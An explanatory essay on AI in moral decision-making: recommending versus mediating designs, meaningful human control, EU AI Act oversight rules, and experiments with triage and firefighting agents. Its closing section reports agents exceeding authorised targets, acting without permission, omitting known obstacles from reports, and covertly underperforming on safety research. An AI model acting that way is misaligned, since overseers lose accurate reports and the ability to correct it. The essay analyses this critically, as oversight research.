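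They also compare justification with legal appeals. An appeals court reviews the reasons that a trial judge gave and doesn't try to discover what the judge was really thinking. A hospital would likewise owe Ben an argument for giving the kidney to Ana. It might compare how much each patient needs a transplant, how likely the operation is to succeed and how many years of good health would follow. It might also rule out some considerations, such as race or religion.

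Babic and colleagues want people to write these justifications. They doubt that software can decide which moral principle should take priority, and they don't think a survey can settle it, because a majority can be wrong. They say that requiring a justification gives others something to challenge, makes a society reflect on its rules, and shows respect to the person who lost out. They also acknowledge that an institution could use justifications merely to placate people.

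Their own examples suggest that justification needs explanation. In one, a hospital treats the sickest patients first and ends up refusing Black patients four times as often as White ones. The rule may still be sound if the White patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. Someone has to investigate how the measure works to find out which is true.

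Ben faces the same problem if his record mistakenly includes another patient's heart disease. The hospital could give a good moral argument for preferring patients with healthy hearts, but the argument wouldn't apply to him. He needs to see which facts the hospital used to judge whether its justification is sound.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they are mainly about different people. While she is still deciding, the doctor needs to know what the software took into account, whereas Ben needs to know afterwards why the decision was right. The papers do disagree about whether an approximate explanation is good enough for the doctor. Baum and colleagues hope it is, but Babic and colleagues think such explanations are bound to fail. The study in which radiologists did better with highlighted X-rays suggests that Babic and colleagues are too pessimistic, at least about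 decisions that have a right answer.

### When good reasons leave the choice open

Both papers assume that reasons can guide the doctor to a decision. Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that good reasons often support several options without making any of them best.

"Meaningful human control" began as a demand about autonomous weapons. People realised that putting a human somewhere in the process achieves little if the machine acts too fast for that person to intervene. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the idea into a theory with two conditions:

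- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the situation.
- **Tracing:** at least one person understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its behaviour.

The "system" includes the people and institutions around the software. In the kidney case, tracking would mean that the hospital's whole procedure responds to things like need and waiting time, so a relevant change in a patient's condition could change the result. Tracing would fail if the hospital named a doctor as responsible but gave her no training and no time to question the ranking.

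Kozlovski's objection starts from an example by the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone is choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither is better, but they aren't exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer should settle the choice, and few people would think it does. The same may be true of Ana and Ben. If a new test showed that Ana would gain one extra month, a doctor who had been torn between them would probably still be torn.

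This is a problem for tracking, because software has to produce some output even when the reasons don't favour one patient. Designers could restrict it to good reasons, or to reasons that an authority has approved, but such reasons can support both patients. They could instead give each reason a number. That always produces a ranking, but Kozlovski argues that the numbers may measure something that doesn't exist. A year of waiting and a year of life have no natural common unit. The scores at the start of this section have the same flaw, since dividing by the better patient's figure was only one of many ways to set the scale.

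It is also a problem for tracing. Suppose the software correctly explains that it chose Ana because she would gain more years. Ben's longer wait was a reason to choose him, and the explanation leaves out why that counted for less. Kozlovski thinks the explanation may be enough for deciding whether the doctor deserves blame, because it shows that the choice didn't rest on an obviously bad reason. It isn't enough for the doctor to justify the choice to Ben. It also doesn't make the choice an expression of her own values, because she may have accepted a trade-off that the software's designers made.

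Software could make no recommendation when the reasons don't settle the choice. Kozlovski warns that such cases may be so common that the software would be of little use. This objection is weaker against a mediating design, which can still supply facts without making a recommendation.

Someone must still choose, and the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that people can create a new reason to favour one of the options by committing themselves to it. This makes sense when choosing a career, but it is less attractive when allocating a kidney, because Ben's chances of getting it would depend on which doctor was on duty. It would be fairer for the hospital or the national transplant service to commit publicly to a weighting before anyone knows which patients it will favour.

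The software could then show how the choice depends on that commitment. It could report that Ana ranks first if years gained get more than 62% of the weight, and that the hospital has set that weight at 70%, instead of reporting "Ana: 0.76, Ben: 0.65". The doctor could tell Ben which policy put Ana ahead of him, and Ben could argue that the policy is wrong. The scale would still be artificial, but everyone could see the judgement built into it.

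Open choices also make individual justifications less reliable as a safeguard. Suppose software handles 100 cases, each between a patient from the city and one from the countryside, with the reasons evenly balanced. If it favours the city patient in 80 of them, the hospital could still give an acceptable justification for each decision. Choosing at random would favour the city patient about 50 times, with a standard deviation of five. A result of 80 would therefore be almost impossible by chance, but only someone who looks at all the cases together would notice it.

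### An adviser that recommends or an assistant that asks

Philosophers have proposed moral versions of both designs. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes an AI adviser that Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed in 2018. The user states their values, and the adviser works out what those values imply for the decision and recommends an action. In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an AI that instead acts like Socrates and prompts the user to think more carefully.

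Suppose the doctor says that years gained matter twice as much as waiting time. With the same scoring as before, the adviser would give Ana 0.73 and Ben 0.67, and recommend Ana. It would recommend Ana however long Ben had waited, because his waiting score is already at its maximum. The doctor may not have realised that her values, scored this way, have that consequence.

A Socratic assistant could use the same calculation to ask her whether she would still choose Ana if Ben had waited 20 years. If she wouldn't, she has learned that "twice as much" doesn't describe what she believes. The adviser's recommendation could teach her the same thing, but only if she asked what it was based on.

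The main objection to the adviser is that people often don't know exactly what they value until they see what those values imply, so an adviser that treats their first statement as final may give them a precise answer to the wrong question. The adviser's defenders can reply that users can revise the statement and ask again. Babic and colleagues, who include Savulescu, recommend a similar back-and-forth between principles and intuitions for using public opinion to guide policy. The reply works if the adviser encourages people to revise their values. If it only produces recommendations, a busy doctor may accept the first one.

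Another worry is that the adviser would apply the user's bad values. If a doctor thought that foreigners deserved less care, it would recommend giving them less. Designers could forbid some values, but then the adviser would no longer rely only on the user's. In a hospital this seems an acceptable compromise, because doctors shouldn't allocate public resources by their private values.

Erler and Müller raise more practical concerns. The adviser might be worse than its maker promises, and a company could design it to nudge users towards choices that benefit the company. They suggest certification, and they want the adviser to give a detailed justification for every recommendation. They note that universities already examine students in ethics, so it may be possible to test moral advice. Such tests could catch bad logic and missing facts, but they would be less useful for detecting a slight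 bias towards one of several defensible options.

The Socratic assistant makes no recommendations, but its questions can still steer people. "How would you explain this to Ben's children?" favours Ben, and "How many years of life would you be giving up?" favours Ana. Designers could reduce this by making the assistant ask matching questions about both patients, but they would still have to decide which questions are worth asking.

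Questions also can't supply missing facts, so it makes sense to combine them with evidence, which the Socratic approach allows. The doctor could see the facts about both patients, choose provisionally, and then answer questions about cases in which her reasoning would lead to a conclusion she doesn't want to accept.

### How AI advice shifts moral judgements

Experiments can show whether advice influences moral judgements even when nobody knows the right answer. Researchers advise some people to choose an option and others to reject it. Suppose 70% of doctors choose Ana when the software recommends her, and 40% choose her when it recommends Ben. Then at least 30% of doctors would choose whichever patient the software recommended.

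In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl report that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. They showed one of these arguments to each of 767 Americans, then asked them to judge a dilemma of this kind. People's judgements tended to follow the argument they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said the argument hadn't influenced them.

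In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the same researchers tested whether giving reasons for advice made a difference. People followed advice that came with an argument no more readily than advice without one, including when they believed it came from a human moral adviser. The researchers suspect that people welcome any advice as an easy way out of a dilemma.

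The experiment suggests that many people won't use the reasons software gives them, which complicates the argument that software should give reasons. It doesn't refute Baum and colleagues, whose claim is only that reasons put people in a position to decide responsibly. The dilemmas were also imaginary, and the participants didn't have to defend their answers to anyone. A doctor who expects Ben to ask questions may read the reasons more carefully.

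The Behavioural Insights Team's trial is the closest thing to a test of a Socratic assistant. Its reflective questions made the people who finished more consistent across two versions of a moral dilemma. Consistency is a reasonable measure when there is no agreed answer, because treating identical cases differently is usually a mistake. But it doesn't show that a choice is right, since a doctor who always chose the younger patient would also be perfectly consistent.

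### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules on both oversight and explanation, mostly for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Either design could meet these requirements, since the article doesn't require software to explain every recommendation or to withhold recommendations.

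Article 86 lets affected people demand an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and they must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This goes some way towards the justification that Babic and colleagues want, because it covers more than the software's calculation, but the hospital doesn't have to show that its choice was morally right.

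Ben may be wrong about this. Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. Software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device falls under Annex I instead.

In July 2026, the EU delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the delay covers organisations that use these systems as well as those that supply them.

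| Duty | Uses listed in Annex III | Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Article 14) | From 2 December 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Explanation (Article 86) | Formally since 2 August 2026 | Not covered |

The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* delays only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it took effect on the Act's general start date. But the delayed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so it isn't clear that anyone can use the right Article 86 grants before December 2027.

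If a system is already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply, the rules cover it only if its design later changes significantly. A private clinic could therefore keep using an unchanged system indefinitely without having to meet the oversight rules. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

Even when the right to an explanation applies, the organisation that made the decision supplies the explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this matters whenever the two sides want different things. A developer and a doctor both want a diagnostic tool to work, but a bank that has refused a loan wants an explanation the customer can't challenge, and methods such as LIME and SHAP let it pick a convenient one without anyone noticing.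 A hospital that expects Ben to complain has a similar incentive. Bordt and colleagues think outsiders would usually learn more by testing the decisions themselves. In the kidney case, an independent examiner could change only Ben's postcode and see whether he moves up the list.

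## Do these designs suit AI agents that make moral choices?

In the kidney case, nothing happens until the doctor acts, so she can always overrule the software. An AI agent acts itself. A firefighting robot that finds an injured person in a burning office might carry the person out, or fight the fire first, before anyone has seen its reasons.

An artificial moral agent is an AI agent built to weigh moral considerations when it chooses what to do. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues give three criteria for one: it responds to its surroundings, acts without direct input from a person and copes with varied situations. All three concern behaviour, so a fire service's robot can meet them without caring what happens to the victim. Amanda Sharkey argues that words like "moral" therefore don't apply to machines. But whatever the fire service calls the robot, someone still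 has to decide which choices to leave to it.

### Should an agent make such choices at all?

One common objection is that people don't agree on an ethical theory, so programmers can't give a machine the correct one. Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan reply that people disagree about human decisions too, and that what matters is how the machine's decisions turn out. This is a fair answer about disagreement, but it doesn't address who is responsible for those decisions. If a robot leaves someone behind, the family may want a person to answer for it, even if robots save more lives on average. Reiter and colleagues also report a worry that handing such decisions to machines makes people feel more distant from the victims.

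Supporters of artificial moral agents point to faster decisions and fewer human errors. Some also think these agents are inevitable, since self-driving cars already act where lives are at stake. Critics reply that people can choose whether to adopt such agents, because laws and public pressure can keep machines from being used for a given job.

Limiting robots to practical tasks wouldn't avoid the problem, because they may still have to choose whom to save.

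### Four ways to divide the decisions

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams*, treat a moral decision as several jobs that a team can share. Someone has to notice that a situation is morally sensitive, find out which values apply, make the decision, and explain the moral background to anyone who takes over. An agent might do some of these jobs well and others badly. A robot could recognise that a choice is sensitive, for instance, without being fit to make it.

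A fire service could divide the work with its robot in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | In the burning office |
|---|---|
| The person decides | The robot reports what it has found, and the commander tells it what to do |
| The agent proposes | The robot recommends carrying the victim out first and waits for approval |
| The agent hands over sensitive cases | The robot clears debris by itself but asks the commander whether to help the victim or fight the fire first |
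| The agent acts within limits set beforehand | The robot chooses by rules that the commander approved before the fire |

Keeping every moral decision for a person is safe only if that person notices when one is coming. People miss these decisions when they have too much to watch and lose track, or have too little to do and get drowsy. The agent then carries on with its work and makes the decision by default.

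### Three agents in a crowded hospital

van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, tested three of these arrangements with seven health professionals in the Netherlands. Each professional sent simulated pandemic patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, 16 patients at a time. There weren't enough beds, and patients got worse while they waited. The professionals worked alone first, then with an agent that gave advice, then with one that handed over sensitive cases, and finally with one that made every decision using values they had stated beforehand.

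Five of the seven participants ranked the advising agent first, mainly because they kept complete control. Six liked the fully autonomous agent least, because they couldn't overrule it. Participants felt less responsible for the patients as the agent did more. On a scale from 1 to 5, their responsibility ratings averaged about 4.6 with advice and 4.2 with handovers, and were lowest when the agent decided everything.

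The agent that handed over sensitive cases made the work faster, but most of the professionals struggled to keep an overview. If the agent assigned the last intensive care bed to one of its patients, the professionals had different options for their own patients, so they felt they had to watch the agent's patients too. Dividing decisions case by case works less well when the cases compete for the same beds.

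The professionals rarely read the agents' explanations during the task, though afterwards they called the explanations useful. One said of the autonomous agent, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". When the advising agent disagreed with them, many took this as a sign to change their decision, because they thought its advice reflected what doctors generally do. One said that "all those other doctors probably know best".

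The researchers had in fact built the advice from the choices of ten non-experts. A line stating whose choices the agent had learned from might have corrected this mistake, but an explanation of why the agent recommended the ward for one patient wouldn't have.

After switching to the agent that handed over cases, five professionals wished they still had the advising agent's survival statistics. This slightly supports mediating designs, because the statistics were information about the patients that the professionals could use quickly.

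None of the professionals felt that stating their values beforehand gave them control over the agent, perhaps because each preference changed a patient's score only slightly. The agent gave patients 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average symptoms and 1 for mild symptoms. It then added or subtracted a quarter of a point for each preference the professional had stated about age, occupation, gender and children. Patients with 2.5 points or more were assigned to intensive care, and those with at least 1.5 but less than 2.5 to the ward.

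Suppose a nurse tells the agent to favour people under 60, medical workers and parents, and states no gender preference. Each answer sounds mild, but the agent would treat these two patients as follows.

| Patient | Symptoms | Adjustment | Score | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired builder, 70, no children | Severe (3) | −0.75 | 2.25 | Ward |
| Doctor, 40, with children | Average (2) | +0.75 | 2.75 | Intensive care |

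The sicker patient goes to the ward. The nurse might never have agreed to this if the questionnaire had shown her the two patients instead of covering age, work and family in separate questions. The version that handed over sensitive cases might not have given her this decision either, because it handed over a choice between patients only when their scores were equal and one bed remained.

Seven people are too few to show which arrangement is best, and one of them missed the handover round because of a technical fault. Everyone worked with the agents in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected their opinions. The researchers studied how the professionals experienced each arrangement and didn't compare the quality of their decisions.

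### An AI expert or a human one

*Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger experiment that compared an AI with a human expert doing the same job. It put 428 people in charge of simulated drones. Some delivered gas masks after a chemical accident, and others shot down a drone carrying a bomb, knowing that the crash might kill people below.

In one example, an operator could fly the masks to a place with an 83% chance of saving 34 people or to one with a 51% chance of saving 87. The second choice saves more people on average (44 against 28) but is more likely to save no one. Operators had 30 seconds to decide. Each made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI, and both gave advice of the same quality.

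| Average rating | Human expert | AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (0 to 7) | 5.15 | 5.66 |
| Moral trust (0 to 7) | 5.00 | 4.46 |
| Moral responsibility for the harm (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 2.64 |

People had less moral trust in the AI than in the human but still followed it. In the first two decisions, they rejected the AI's choice about as often as the human's. By the fourth, they rejected the AI's choice 38% of the time and the human's 43%. Moral trust seems to have mattered less than confidence in the AI's ability, even though the decisions were moral.

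Operators held themselves equally responsible whether the expert was a human or an AI. They also held the AI's programmer (3.69) and seller (3.81) partly responsible, though neither knew about the particular emergency. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that a human expert who is involved but has little control could become a scapegoat for what the AI proposed.

The experiment also compared an expert who advised the operator, as happened for half of the operators, with an expert who made the decision but let the operator veto it. This made no reliable difference to trust or reliance. However, the two versions were very similar, because operators in both had to actively choose another option if they disagreed and were told that they were ultimately responsible.

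Neither expert ever gave clearly bad advice, so the experiment can't show whether people would have stopped a terrible decision. Stopping such decisions is the main reason for giving people a veto.

### A robot that hands over the hardest choices

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, studied handovers of moral decisions with 72 people and simulated firefighting robots. Each person worked with two robots to rescue victims from a 14-office building before it collapsed. The robots estimated how morally sensitive each decision was, made the less sensitive ones themselves and handed the rest to the person. People could take any decision from the robot or give one to it.

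The estimates came from a survey. Firefighters in Rotterdam named the features that matter, and 54 people rated how sensitive various situations were. The researchers then fitted a formula to the ratings for each kind of decision. When a robot finds someone with mild injuries in a burning office, the formula is

sensitivity = 2.20 + 0.31 × number of victims + adjustments for smoke and fire source

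The formula adds 1.73 if nobody has found the source of the fire. It subtracts 0.41 if smoke is spreading at normal speed and 2.22 if it is spreading slowly. The survey also showed that people became uncomfortable with a robot deciding once sensitivity passed about 4.2. The researchers set the two robots' limits on either side of this, at 3.5 and 5.0.

| Victims | Smoke | Fire source | Sensitivity | Cautious robot (limit 3.5) | Autonomous robot (limit 5.0) |
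|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Known | 2.10 | Decides | Decides |
| 1 | Fast | Unknown | 4.24 | Hands over | Decides |
| 4 | Fast | Unknown | 5.17 | Hands over | Hands over |

Across the whole task, the cautious robot handed over 71% of decisions and the autonomous one handed over 19%. People rated the cautious robot higher on moral trust (5.8 against 5.4 on a scale from 0 to 7) and overrode its handover choices less often. They trusted the two robots' abilities about equally.

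The researchers also measured meaningful human control. They scored each person by the weakest of several measures: how much control they felt, how well they followed the situation, how well they understood the robot, how appropriately they intervened, and how responsible they felt. The score was 51% with the cautious robot and 47% with the autonomous one.

This difference is small, and part of it comes from how it was measured. With the autonomous robot, people lost points if they failed to take back a decision with a sensitivity of 4.2 or more. The cautious robot handed all of those decisions to people, so they couldn't miss any. Giving people more decisions also had a drawback. With the cautious robot, the weakest measure was more often people's sense of being in control of the task, which included keeping an overview and coping with time pressure.

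It is also unclear how many people want a more cautious robot. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed the difference between the two robots, and 22 of those 38 preferred the cautious one. Most participants were university-educated adults under 35, and an experienced fire officer might want more or fewer interruptions than they did.

### What the explanations did

Each person in the firefighting study received one of three kinds of message when a robot allocated a decision. The basic message described the situation, the options and the sensitivity score. The second kind added SHAP credits, which showed how much each feature had contributed to the score. The third added the possible good and bad consequences of each option instead of SHAP credits.

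This is close to a direct comparison of the two designs for an agent that acts. The SHAP credits explain a score the robot has already produced, while the consequences are information about the decision itself, much as evaluative AI gives evidence on every option.

People took more decisions back from the robots when they saw the consequences than when they saw either of the other messages. With the autonomous robot, the difference grew once sensitivity passed 4.1, so seeing the consequences seems to have drawn people's attention to the cases where they were more likely to want a say. The SHAP credits, which show the commander that fast smoke raised the score but not what will happen to the victim, had no such effect.

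The effect was weak, and neither trust nor the overall control score differed reliably between the messages. Most people rescued every victim whichever message they saw, so the experiment couldn't show whether anyone benefited when people took over more decisions.

### The burning office under both designs

In the table's middle row, a robot finds one person with mild injuries, smoke is spreading fast, and nobody knows where the fire started. If the robot puts out the fire first, falling iron may block the exit, but if it carries the person out first, the fire may spread.

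Under the recommendation design, the robot picks "carry them out first" and explains that the smoke is spreading fast. If it waits for approval, the commander can still refuse, but she has to judge the robot's answer before she has worked out her own. If it doesn't wait, she gets the explanation when the robot is already on its way out. A doctor at least gets an after-the-fact explanation before the treatment, but an agent's partner may get it only after the agent has acted.

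Late explanations are still useful. After the fire, the commander can find out why the robot left the flames burning, decide whether that was a good reason, and change its rules before the next fire. The families can also ask her what happened.

Under the mediating design, the robot sends the commander both sets of consequences and asks what to do. She might know that a second crew is about to reach that floor and can deal with any spreading fire. The robot may not have this information, but she can consider it alongside the consequences straight away.

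A mediating display can still omit a good option. In another part of the simulation, people had to decide whether to send firefighters into a dangerously hot building for a critically injured victim. Sending them could be safe if the robot first put out one of the large fires. A display that compared only "send them in" with "keep them out" would leave out this third option.

Neither version of the mediating design works if the robot makes the decision itself, because no person is forming an answer while it acts. The design would have to move earlier, to when the commander sets the robot's limits. Before approving its rules, she could see what the robot would do in cases from past fires, along with the likely consequences. The hospital agent needed this kind of preview, since a few mild preferences were enough to put the sicker patient on the ward. Researchers in these studies haven't compared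 such previews with an ordinary questionnaire.

### Time pressure and the number of decisions

Handing over sensitive decisions can leave a person with the hardest ones at the worst time. For sending firefighters to a critically injured victim in a very hot building, with the victim far from the source of the fire, the researchers' formula is

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until the building may collapse

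With 50 minutes left, sensitivity is 3.97, so the cautious robot hands the decision to the commander. The autonomous robot doesn't ask for help until about 29 minutes are left, so she loses more than 20 minutes in which she could have been thinking about the problem. Each simulated minute lasted six seconds, which would have left her under three minutes of real time before the building could collapse.

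A better robot would warn the commander early that a sensitive decision is likely and start sending her the facts then. The pilots' system did something similar by marking problems at nearby airports throughout the flight. If there is time for only one line, a recommendation may be the best the robot can offer. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that the recommendation should name the value behind it, such as saving the largest number of people. The commander can reject that value faster than she can check a calculation.

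Review time is another problem when a robot makes many decisions. If a robot makes 200 choices during an incident and the commander takes 20 seconds to review each one, reviewing them all would take her about 67 minutes. She would need about 47 minutes if the robot handed over 71% of them, as the cautious robot did, and about 13 minutes if it handed over 19%. Presenting evidence on every option would probably make each review longer.

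People don't reliably step in when an agent keeps a sensitive decision for itself. When the autonomous robot kept a decision with a sensitivity of 4.2 or more, people took it back only 27% of the time on average. If the robot kept 20 such decisions out of the 200, the commander would take back about five. Some of the other 15 may have been fine to leave to the robot, because 4.2 marks the point where people felt uncomfortable and doesn't prove that a human should decide. But a fire service can't assume that a commander who has the right to intervene will catch the rest.

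This favours limits that make the agent wait for someone's answer, at least for the few choices where a mistake could kill someone and a delay would not. For small, frequent choices, reviewing a sample afterwards makes better use of the commander's time than asking her to approve each one.

### Who chooses the facts?

A dermatologist who doubts the software can look at the spot herself, but a commander outside a burning building may see only what the robot sends. The robot's choice of facts can therefore steer the commander more strongly, and she has less chance of noticing.

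A robot that makes a recommendation chooses an action first and then selects facts to justify it. A mediating design avoids this problem, but something still has to list the consequences. In the firefighting study, the researchers wrote them by hand before the experiment, from their knowledge of the task. A real robot would have to predict the consequences, and it could get them wrong or leave some out. The good results for this kind of message therefore depend on well-chosen consequences and don't show how well a robot's own list would work.

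The fire service could specify a short set of facts that the robot must always report, such as the number of victims, the time left, the exits and any rooms it hasn't searched. The robot would have to write "unknown" where it had no answer, so that the commander wouldn't mistake a missing fact for good news. Live video would let her check some entries. All of this takes her attention, so the list can't be long.

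### When an agent doesn't report its own choices

Both designs depend on the agent asking when it should and reporting honestly what it did. Tests of recent AI agents, which mostly write code and use computers, show that neither behavior is guaranteed.

OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond an authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the next version could carry on with a task without asking the user for permission, and was less reliable at explaining what it had done. OpenAI decided not to release it. An organisation that relies on limits set beforehand therefore has to test them again whenever the agent changes.

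Reports can also mislead by omission. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A firefighting robot with the same fault might report that it had searched a floor but not mention that one office was locked. The commander would then have no reason to send anyone there, and an explanation of how the robot had searched the other rooms wouldn't help her.

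Moral considerations can affect an agent's work even when nobody asks it to make a moral decision. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as research on AI capabilities. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* adds that the gap shrank to 0.75 percentage points when OpenAI excluded all runs in which the model's written reasoning expressed ethical doubt. This links the doubts to the worse work but doesn't prove they caused it, since the tasks that raised doubts may have differed in other ways.

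Some of those doubts may have been reasonable. Safety researchers sometimes have to build harmful behaviour to study it, and an agent that declined to help could be making a defensible choice. The problem is that its human partner didn't know it had made that choice. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, argued that an aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help.

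If the agent had refused openly, the researcher would have known that the work was unfinished and why. She could then have explained the purpose of the experiment, changed it if the objection was sound, or given the task to a colleague or another model. IT之家 describes a project that made no progress for days with Astra and moved quickly once the researcher switched models. A refusal on the first day could have saved most of that time. It would also have protected her conclusions, because a researcher who doesn't know that the agent held back may blame a good method for the poor results.

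Refusing openly has drawbacks. An agent that refuses too readily is of little use, and in a fire even a justified refusal takes time to read. But the commander can count open refusals, see which were mistaken and have the limits changed, whereas she can't correct a choice she doesn't know about. If a robot stops short of an office because its rules rate the risk as too high, it should report which office it skipped, that nobody has searched it, and why it stopped. She can then overrule the robot or send a crew.
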